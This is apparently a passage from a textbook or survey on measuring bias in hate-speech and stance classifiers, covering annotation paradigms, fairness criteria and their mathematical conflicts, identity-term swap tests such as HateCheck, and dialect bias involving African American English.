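Researchers disagree about what to do with split votes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In *prescriptive* annotation, people apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, and in *descriptive* annotation, they give their own opinion. The researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives each group's agreement as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

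| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help, so people given one apparently rely on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, which is good evidence for the view that a written definition can settle most cases. Supporters of this view can add that a platform needs one policy for everybody, and that users can read and challenge a published rule but not the private opinions of five anonymous annotators. Written rules may matter even more for LLM annotators, which can't ask what a researcher meant. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) refined their guidelines over several rounds for six tasks from management research, and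 agreement between LLMs and people rose by 0.1 to 0.5 on a similar kappa scale.

Some disagreement also arises because people label inconsistently. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label the same items twice, two weeks apart. When judging whether posts were offensive, people agreed with each other 68% of the time and with their own earlier answers only 74% of the time. The two figures would be about equal if people had no lasting differences of opinion, so the six-point gap suggests that such differences explain only about a fifth of the disagreement. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose 50 posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

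The opposing view, often called *perspectivism*, is that some disagreement is legitimate and that datasets should preserve it. Whoever writes detailed guidelines still makes a political choice for everyone. One team could write a rule that "illegals" is always hateful and another that it never is, and both might reach a kappa of 0.78. Guidelines also don't fully override annotators' habits. Röttger and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment by Sap and others, targeted prompts reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in annotation.

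Perspectivists also argue that the minority may know more than the majority. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. If insiders make up a fifth of the annotators and correctly read a phrase as a joke, the others will usually outvote them, and hiring more annotators in the same proportions makes that more likely.

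One way to preserve such views is to predict them. In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns from individual votes and information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's social groups. The user then chooses the jury's composition, and the model predicts how each member would vote. In the example about "illegals", a jury of six liberals and six conservatives would be expected to cast 55% of its votes for "hateful". The user sees that the jury is split, which a single label would hide.

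Critics of this approach can reply that group membership is a poor predictor of an individual's judgement. Even in the invented example, a fifth of liberals disagree with the liberal majority. Xu and Jurgens report that adding demographic information sometimes improves predictions very little, and that predictions based on few annotators or broad categories can turn into stereotypes, as happened with the persona prompts. A platform still has to remove the post or leave it up, so somebody has to choose the jury, which is as political a choice as writing the guidelines.

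A detailed written rule seems more appropriate for moderation, provided that the people it affects have a say in it. A platform has to decide each case under a single policy, and publishing that policy at least lets people see what the platform chose. Such a rule is less appropriate for research on what people find offensive, because disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

The choice also affects measurements of bias. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 posts. Liberal annotators consider 25 posts hateful, including all 20 flagged posts. Conservative annotators consider only 10 hateful, all of which were flagged. Measured against the liberal labels, the classifier has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 20%. Against the conservative labels, the rates are 11% and 0%. If conservatives wrote most of the ten flagged posts that the two groups disagree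 about, the classifier will look biased against conservatives when measured against the conservative labels, but not against the liberal ones. If a written rule sets the labels, there is one set of error rates, and an annotator who departs from the rule has made a mistake. A perspectivist would report both sets and would still need an argument about which should count.

### Adjusting a model to one annotator

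Instead of averaging opinions, a researcher could adjust a model to label texts as a particular person would. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, propose a cheap way to do this for the labels "left", "centre" and "right". An LLM gives each label a raw score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Xia and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct only the scores:

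- left: z_L − s − g/2
- centre: z_C + μg
- right: z_R + μs − g/2

Here z is the original score. The correction computes s and g from the model's internal representation of the text. A positive s moves the label to the right, a negative s moves it to the left, and g, which is never negative, moves it towards the centre. The constant μ, between 0 and 1, limits how much the centre and right scores change. Suppose the original scores for left, centre and right are 2, 1 and 0.5, which give "left" a probability of 63%. With s = 1, g = 0 and μ = 1, the scores become 1, 1 and 1.5, and "right" becomes the most probable label at 45%.

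Xia and colleagues tested the method on MITweet, a set of tweets with ideology labels on twelve topics. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 47% to 67% for Llama-3-8B, both small models that were already old in 2026. The comparison with ordinary prompting is uneven because they trained the correction on 20% of the labelled examples for each topic, while the best prompts contained only five examples per label.

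The experiment also doesn't show that the method can capture an individual's point of view, because Xia and colleagues trained and tested it on the dataset's own labels and report no results for separate annotators. They describe the original problem as ideological bias, since Qwen labelled almost everything "left". But a model also gave that label to a tweet that demanded stronger border control as the only way to restore order, a mistake that a left-wing annotator would be very unlikely to make. The correction may mostly have taught the models to use the other two labels.

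## Measuring unequal error between groups

A researcher who has a reference label for every post can count a classifier's errors separately for each group. Whether the classifier looks biased depends on which counts the researcher compares. Suppose the Albion and Rovers fans from the first section now write 1,000 posts each, and 100 of the Albion posts and 300 of the Rovers posts are hateful. As before, the classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest in both groups.

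| | Albion fans | Rovers fans |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 90 | 70 |
| All posts flagged | 170 (17%) | 310 (31%) |
| Precision | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |

### Four fairness criteria

In the formulas below, G is the author's group (A for Albion, R for Rovers). Y is 1 if the reference label is "hateful" and 0 if it is not, and F is 1 if the classifier flags the post. The vertical bar means "given that".

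*Demographic parity* means that the classifier flags the same share of each group's posts:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = R)

This classifier fails, with 17% against 31%.

*Equal opportunity* means that it catches the same share of each group's hateful posts:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = R)

The classifier passes, with 80% for both groups.

*Equalised odds* adds the same condition for harmless posts, so the false positive rates have to match too:

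P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = R), for y = 0 and y = 1

It passes again, since both false positive rates are 10%.

*Predictive parity* means that precision is the same for both groups:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = R)

It fails badly here, since more than half of the flags on Albion posts are mistakes, compared with less than a quarter of those on Rovers posts.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity here, because flagging 31% of Albion posts would mean flagging at least 210 harmless ones. A classifier with very unequal error rates could still pass.

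The name "equal opportunity" comes from cases like lending, where Y = 1 is the good outcome and people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. In moderation, the good outcome for an author is that a harmless post stays up, so the closest equivalent is an equal false positive rate. In practice, researchers apply the formula to whichever label they coded as 1. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, calculated the gap twice for each target, once with "favour" as 1 and once with "against".

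### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict in the example is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be prevalence, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Out of N posts, the classifier flags pN(1 − FNR) hateful ones and (1 − p)N × FPR harmless ones, so

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

If both groups have the same error rates, only p can differ, and precision rises with it. Solving for the false positive rate gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to prove the general result:

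FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a platform requires the same precision and the same false negative rate for both groups. The false positive rate must then be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of a group's posts that are hateful. This ratio is 1/9 for Albion and 3/7 for Rovers, so the false positive rate for Rovers fans will be almost four times that for Albion fans. If precision is 70% and the classifier catches 80% of hateful posts, the false positive rates are 3.8% for Albion and 14.7% for Rovers.

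The equation allows two exceptions. Either the groups have equal prevalence, or precision is 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero for every group even if the classifier misses some hateful posts.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with equally accurate high-risk ratings for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

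Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that output probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of posts scored 0.7 are hateful, whichever group wrote them. The second is that hateful posts have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmless posts do too.

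The football example shows why these conditions clash. Let h be the average score of harmless posts and k the average score of hateful posts. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its prevalence, so 0.9h + 0.1k = 0.1 for Albion and 0.7h + 0.3k = 0.3 for Rovers. The only solution is h = 0 and k = 1, which means perfect prediction.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. On five real datasets, they found many models whose false negative rates, false positive rates and precision all differed only slightly between groups. A better classifier could achieve this for the football fans. If it caught 80% of hateful posts in both groups but flagged only 2% of harmless Albion posts and 6% of harmless Rovers posts, precision would be 82% for Albion and 85% for Rovers, and no gap would exceed four percentage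 points.

That usefully corrects the idea that fairness is hopeless, but a margin in percentage points can hide a large ratio. This better classifier is still three times as likely to flag a harmless post if a Rovers fan wrote it. The problem gets worse when hate is rare, as it is on real platforms. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label random samples of tweets from 21 September 2022, and found that 1.7% of those from India and 0.2% of those from Kenya were hateful. A classifier with 50% precision that caught 80% of hateful tweets in both countries would have false positive rates of 1.4% for India and 0.16% for Kenya. The gap is only about 1.2 percentage points, but the Indian rate is more than eight times the Kenyan one.

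### Choosing a criterion

The right criterion depends on whom an error harms. If a platform removes posts automatically, people who write harmless posts need equal false positive rates across groups. A harmless Rovers fan should not face a higher risk of removal because other Rovers fans were abusive. The people whom hateful posts attack need equal false negative rates, and G must then stand for the targeted group instead of the writer's group. Bell and colleagues likewise recommend comparing false negative rates when a classifier decides who gets help.

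Precision matters more when flags go to human reviewers. Reviewers who see that most flags on Albion posts are mistakes will start to discount them. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about calibration. If a score means different things for different groups, its users have a reason to treat those groups differently. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. Demographic parity makes little sense in a study of which fans are more hateful, because the study is meant to measure the difference between groups.

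For automatic removal, equalised odds looks like the best default, although it leaves precision unequal between groups. Chouldechova also leans towards accepting unequal precision, at least in some cases where a high score brings a penalty. But equalised odds depends on accurate reference labels. Her data recorded arrests rather than crimes, so the measured error rates are misleading if the police catch offenders from one group more often. They would also be misleading if annotators misread one group's posts.

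### Changing only the identity term

All four criteria use only the group, the flag and, in three cases, the reference label. Hardt and colleagues proved that such tests can't always distinguish a classifier that misuses group membership from one that relies on legitimate evidence. The table of errors could look the same whether the classifier treats the word "Rovers" as a reason to flag a post or Rovers fans are more sarcastic.

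In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on posts about ten groups. They measured the probability that a model gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one; guessing would achieve 0.5. The average was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for posts about women. The models may have handled women worse, or the posts about women may have been harder to classify. Debevc and colleagues say that showing harm to a group would require matched comparisons.

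A swap test provides such a comparison by changing the identity term and nothing else. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. Under their definition, a classifier is fair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

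for every sentence x and every version x′ with a different identity term. Here f is the classifier's score and ε is the largest difference that the researcher will tolerate. In the example the difference is 0.96.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the label. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so forcing equal scores would leave gay people with less protection. Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic, where they expected such cases to be rarer.

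A classifier can pass a swap test and fail equalised odds, or the reverse. Suppose that all posts mentioning Muslims are about mosques and all posts mentioning gay people are about parades. A classifier could satisfy equalised odds by labelling every post correctly, yet fail a swap test by flagging "The Muslims are holding a parade", a sentence that doesn't occur in the data. A classifier that replaces every identity term with the same placeholder will pass any swap test, but it may fail equalised odds because it is wrong about most posts that mention a mosque.

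Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English test cases that researchers can use for swaps. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 29 "functional tests", each for one kind of sentence. Eighteen cover hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs and misspelled abuse. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

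The researchers made most cases by filling in templates like "I hate [IDENTITY]" with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers kept only cases where at least four agreed with the intended label.

On HateCheck, a BERT model fine-tuned on one set of tweets correctly labelled 35% of the cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups, although the sentences differed only in the group they named. Another BERT model, fine-tuned on different tweets, did worst on disabled people, at 37%, so the training data must account for much of the pattern. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness.

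### The same sentence about women

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether the weakness on women persists in recent LLMs. In September 2026 they ran HateCheck on four models from Chinese companies. For the swap test they used the 421 templates that are identical across all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless.

They measured the *within-template excess error* of each group g:

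Δ_g = average over all templates t of [e_tg − (1/6) Σ e_th]

Here e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it mentions group g, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the six other groups h. If a model misses a hateful template only when it mentions women, that template adds 1 to the total for women. The template adds 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 if the model also misses it for three other groups, and 0 if the model misses it for all seven groups. For hateful templates, the measure is therefore an equal-opportunity gap on matched sentences, with groups defined by whom the sentence attacks.

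Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose label changed with the group | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (not significant) |

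Any of these models would pass an ordinary accuracy check, and the least accurate one has the smallest gap between groups. Overall accuracy falls only slightly when a model does worse on one group out of seven. An excess miss rate of 8.3 percentage points for women lowers the share of all hateful templates caught by about 1.2 points, and balanced accuracy by about 0.6.

Wang and Song describe the gap as a failure of *measurement invariance*, a term from psychological testing for applying the same standard to every group measured. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful templates about women, or 10%, and under 2% of those about the average other group. If a researcher used it to count hateful posts, it would flag about 900 of 1,000 about women and about 985 of 1,000 about another group, and the researcher would conclude that women receive less abuse.

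The models' explanations also differed between groups. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless, with the explanation that it expressed dislike of one individual. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful, with the explanation that it targeted them as a group. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught other versions. In 22 of these, its explanation for women described the remark as personal or as not attacking a group, while its explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. The same pattern appeared in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek. These explanations may not reveal what produced the labels, and Wang and Song treat them only as stated criteria.

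Some of these labels may be defensible. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the identity, so a threat to murder "that woman" may be weaker evidence of a hateful motive than the same threat to "that trans person". The swap would then be asymmetric, as it is with "That's so gay". But this does not justify Hy4's label for "Women are just so sickening", which it also missed. The models also did not consistently treat personal abuse as harmless. All four mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", that the models called hateful.

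Wang and Song tested whether a definition would reduce the gaps by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The data can't rule out a real improvement of up to about four points, but a clear gap remained in both models. The definition raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's explanations for some of the new misses included the fact that the definition did not list immigrants.

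Across all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups, so the raw comparison was uneven. On identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Wang and Song compared 28 model-group pairs, so one or two intervals that just exclude zero could easily be due to chance.

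Over-flagging reclaimed slurs harms the people who use them, even though the error isn't a response to the identity term alone. A different test set could miss this problem. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### Templates and real posts

Swap tests on templates measure how classifiers treat sentences written by researchers, but real posts are harder to classify. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers, including two LLMs with 8 billion parameters, on HateCheck, on existing research datasets and on their sample of random tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on the research datasets and 9% on the random tweets.

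Much of that drop comes from prevalence, because random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in the tweets. The content also differs. Many of the false alarms on real tweets were offensive but not hateful, and others were replies that nobody could judge without the earlier message. Political groups were among the most common targets, and *HateDay* counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as harmless because capitalists are not a protected group, so a classifier that matches one test set's labels will lose points on the other.

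The wording of a template can also change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates for testing toxicity classifiers and wrote 43 variants with similar meanings, for example replacing "is" with "can be described as". They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model and added up the gaps between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. With the new wording, this total fell by 25%, while the same total for false negative rates rose by 127%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models. These models are old, and results from 421 templates depend less on any one phrase than results from five. Still, HateCheck's cases average only nine words, and Wang and Song did not test reworded versions.

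Real posts avoid these problems, but group and content are again confounded. Dubreuil and colleagues reduced this confounding by drawing samples in which both groups had the same number of tweets and the same share in favour of the politician. This removes differences in prevalence, and therefore the conflict between the criteria, but it can't remove unlabelled differences in topic or sarcasm.

One compromise is to swap identity terms in real posts. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues tried this with 2,649 Dutch comments in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025). One method kept only the swaps that a language model scored as at least as probable as the original, but still turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young". Another replaced each term only with terms of the same type and part of speech, and turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". The second method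 also produced ungrammatical sentences, because some Dutch identity terms can be either nouns or adjectives. A classifier that changes its label on such a sentence may be reacting to the bad grammar.

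## Dialect, identity words and writing style as cues

A swap test can show that a classifier reacts to the word "gay", but not why. The usual explanation is that a group marker, which can be a word, a dialect or a way of writing, is correlated with the abusive label in the training data. This happens if posts with the marker are abusive more often in the data than elsewhere, or if annotators misread harmless posts that contain it as abusive. Training then gives the marker weight because this reduces errors on the training posts.

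### Identity words

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier that scored comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

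The cause was visible in the 127,820 training comments, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% ÷ 0.5% × 9.6%). The last column of the table gives the same rough estimate for other words.

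| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Logistic regression shows how such a correlation leads to false alarms. A comment with no informative words would have *s* = −2.24, a probability of 9.6%. If "gay" were the only informative word, training would give it a weight of about 2.56. That would raise *s* to 0.32, so the model would give "I am a gay man" a 58% probability of being toxic. In practice, the model also gives weight to insults in the same comments, which reduces the weight on "gay". But no training set contains every insult, so "gay" keeps some weight as a proxy for the missing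 ones.

Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that could take context into account, but its training data contained too few harmless comments with identity terms for it to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones. Larger language models had the same problem. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes research in which a fine-tuned BERT gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

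To test their explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They chose the passages so that texts containing each of the worst-affected identity terms would be toxic about as often as the average comment of the same length. They accounted for length because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 random article passages instead. They then tested all versions on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic.

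The total gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias, although most of the gap remained. On ordinary comments, the classifier still ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 96% of the time. But the method requires someone to list the terms in advance, and Dixon and colleagues expected more trouble with words like "black" and "white", which have many other uses.

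Identity words can also lead a classifier to miss abuse. The LLMs that Wang and Song tested in 2026 missed more hateful sentences about women than about other groups.

### How the AAE detector works

Dialect is harder to study than individual words because a tweet's record doesn't include its dialect. Most of the studies below use a dialect detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 with a US location and matched each one to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each of the 2.8 million users, they averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block groups the user had tweeted from.

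The detector has four vocabularies, one for each demographic category, and learns how common each word is in each vocabulary. It assigns every word in a tweet to one of them, with a probability proportional to

P(word | k) × (n_k + 10π_k)/(n + 10)

Here k is the vocabulary, π_k is the share of that category in the user's neighbourhoods, n is the number of other words in the tweet, and n_k is how many of those currently belong to vocabulary k. The neighbourhood therefore counts as much as ten words. The program goes through all the tweets 300 times, updating the assignments and vocabularies as it goes.

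Blodgett and colleagues found the spelling "talmbout" (talking about) roughly 810 times as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the other three. If someone whose neighbourhoods are 20% Black tweets only that word, the probability that it came from the Black-aligned vocabulary is 0.2 × 810/(0.2 × 810 + 0.8), or 99.5%. For a word equally common in all four vocabularies, the probability would stay at 20%.

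The detector picks up features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that linguists had already linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as elsewhere. The exception was "brotha", which has spread into general use. The habitual "be" of AAE grammar, as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with mostly Black-aligned language as in tweets by those with mostly white-aligned language.

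But these are features of language, and the detector had no data on anyone's race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. A white user who lives in a mostly Black area counts towards the Black-aligned vocabulary, and a Black user who writes in formal standard English looks white-aligned. When researchers later applied the detector to tweets by people who had reported their race, its AAE score correlated with being African American at only 0.21, partly because many tweets are too short or too formal to contain any dialect. Still, results about "AAE tweets" describe tweets with certain words in them and may not hold for Black users in general.

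### Dialect and toxicity labels

In 2019, two teams used the detector to examine the datasets behind most hate-speech classifiers. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a logistic regression on each of five Twitter datasets, one of which Davidson had helped build. They ran the five classifiers on tweets from users whose language was mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. The table shows each classifier's most frequent abusive label.

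| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others (2017) | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others (2018) | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Nobody had labelled the tweets, so these gaps are differences in outcomes and can't be read as differences in error rates. The Black-aligned tweets may have contained more insults. To examine this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a keyword. One keyword was a reclaimed form of the n-word, which appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and the other was "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier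 trained on the 2017 data put almost every tweet with either word into one of its two abusive classes, regardless of group.

Those two words explain at most about a quarter of the difference. The 2017 classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as hate speech or offensive language, a gap of 13.8 percentage points, and the two keywords account for at most 3.3 of those points. The rest could come from other insults or from harmless features of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues expect harmless features to play a part, but their data can't show how large. They also point out that the detector may recognise AAE by some of the same words that the classifiers use to recognise abuse, which would inflate the gap.

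Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained small neural networks on two of the same datasets and counted their errors against reference labels. The classifier trained on the 2017 data wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned ones. With the 2018 data, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. The opposite mistake was more common for white-aligned tweets. The 2018 classifier labelled 30.5% of problematic white-aligned tweets as normal, compared with 4.2% of problematic AAE tweets.

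The way the tweets were collected explains much of this. Davidson's team searched Twitter in 2017 for terms from a crowdsourced list of hate words. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search returned many AAE tweets, nearly all containing a word from the list. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that 97% of the AAE tweets in their test portion of that dataset were labeled toxic. A classifier trained on such data has very few harmless AAE tweets to learn from. The test portion itself contained only 49. If the 46.3% comes from a similar number, its margin of error is about 14 points either way. The gap between 46.3% and 9.0% is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

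When Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race, the gap was smaller than when tweets were grouped by dialect. The 2017 classifier gave African Americans' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for white people's tweets. That is a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.1 for dialect. One would expect this if dialect affects the classifiers' scores and race affects them only through dialect.

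### Telling annotators about the dialect

The labels may also be wrong. "I saw his ass yesterday" is a harmless way to say "I saw him yesterday" in African American English (AAE), but an annotator who doesn't know the idiom may take it for an insult. Perspective API, whose training data came from such annotators, gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%.

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect changes people's ratings. They had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets, five workers per tweet, in three versions of the task. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and was told that dialect can indicate the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

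| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers themselves took offence. Sap and colleagues conclude that annotators' ignorance of dialect biases the labels and that a short notice can reduce the bias.

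The experiment clearly shows that the notice changes ratings. It is less clear that the notice makes them more accurate, because the study had no independent standard, such as ratings by AAE speakers, and three-quarters of the workers were white. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, some workers may have excused tweets that were abusive in any dialect. Garg and colleagues warn in their survey that information about a post's author can also bring out annotators' prejudices and make the labels worse. This may happen with some annotators, since Sap and colleagues later found that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. In this experiment, though, the notice made workers more lenient on average.

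All these results come from word lists and small networks that are now out of date. Evidence on newer models is less direct. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current "guard models" (language models that screen text for harm), on pairs of sentences with similar wording but different purposes. One pair, from HateCheck, is "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at ranking the harmful sentences above the harmless ones. This suggests that newer systems still rely too much on wording, but the study compared eleven languages and did not test AAE. Wang and Song's 2026 finding that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged some reclaimed slurs also suggests this, but only for a narrow part of the problem.

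### Dialect in stance labels

Stance classifiers could make a different kind of mistake: because most African American voters are Democrats, a model could treat AAE as a sign that the author opposes Donald Trump. Dubreuil and colleagues tested for this in five LLMs, all weak by 2026 standards: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large.

The researchers ran Blodgett's detector on P-Stance, the collection of tweets about Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, and assigned each tweet its most probable dialect. The detector labelled only 339 of 20,914 tweets as AAE. They compared these with balanced samples of tweets in "Standard American English", averaging the results over 1,000 random draws. For each stance, the equal-opportunity gap is the difference between the dialects in the share of tweets with that stance that the model classifies correctly.

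The table gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, for dialect and for text complexity (discussed below). It also shows how often each model failed to choose either "favor" or "against" on P-Stance, although the prompt required it to.

| Model | Dialect gap | Complexity gap | No stance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.09 | 0.12 | 21.7% |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.07 | 61.3% |
| Falcon | 0.07 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
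| FLAN | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.01% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04% |

Dubreuil and colleagues stress in their abstract that LLMs wrongly associate AAE with opposition to Trump. They are much more cautious in their results section, where they report "very little bias" by dialect. They found the association with opposition to Trump in one model, FLAN, and it was small.

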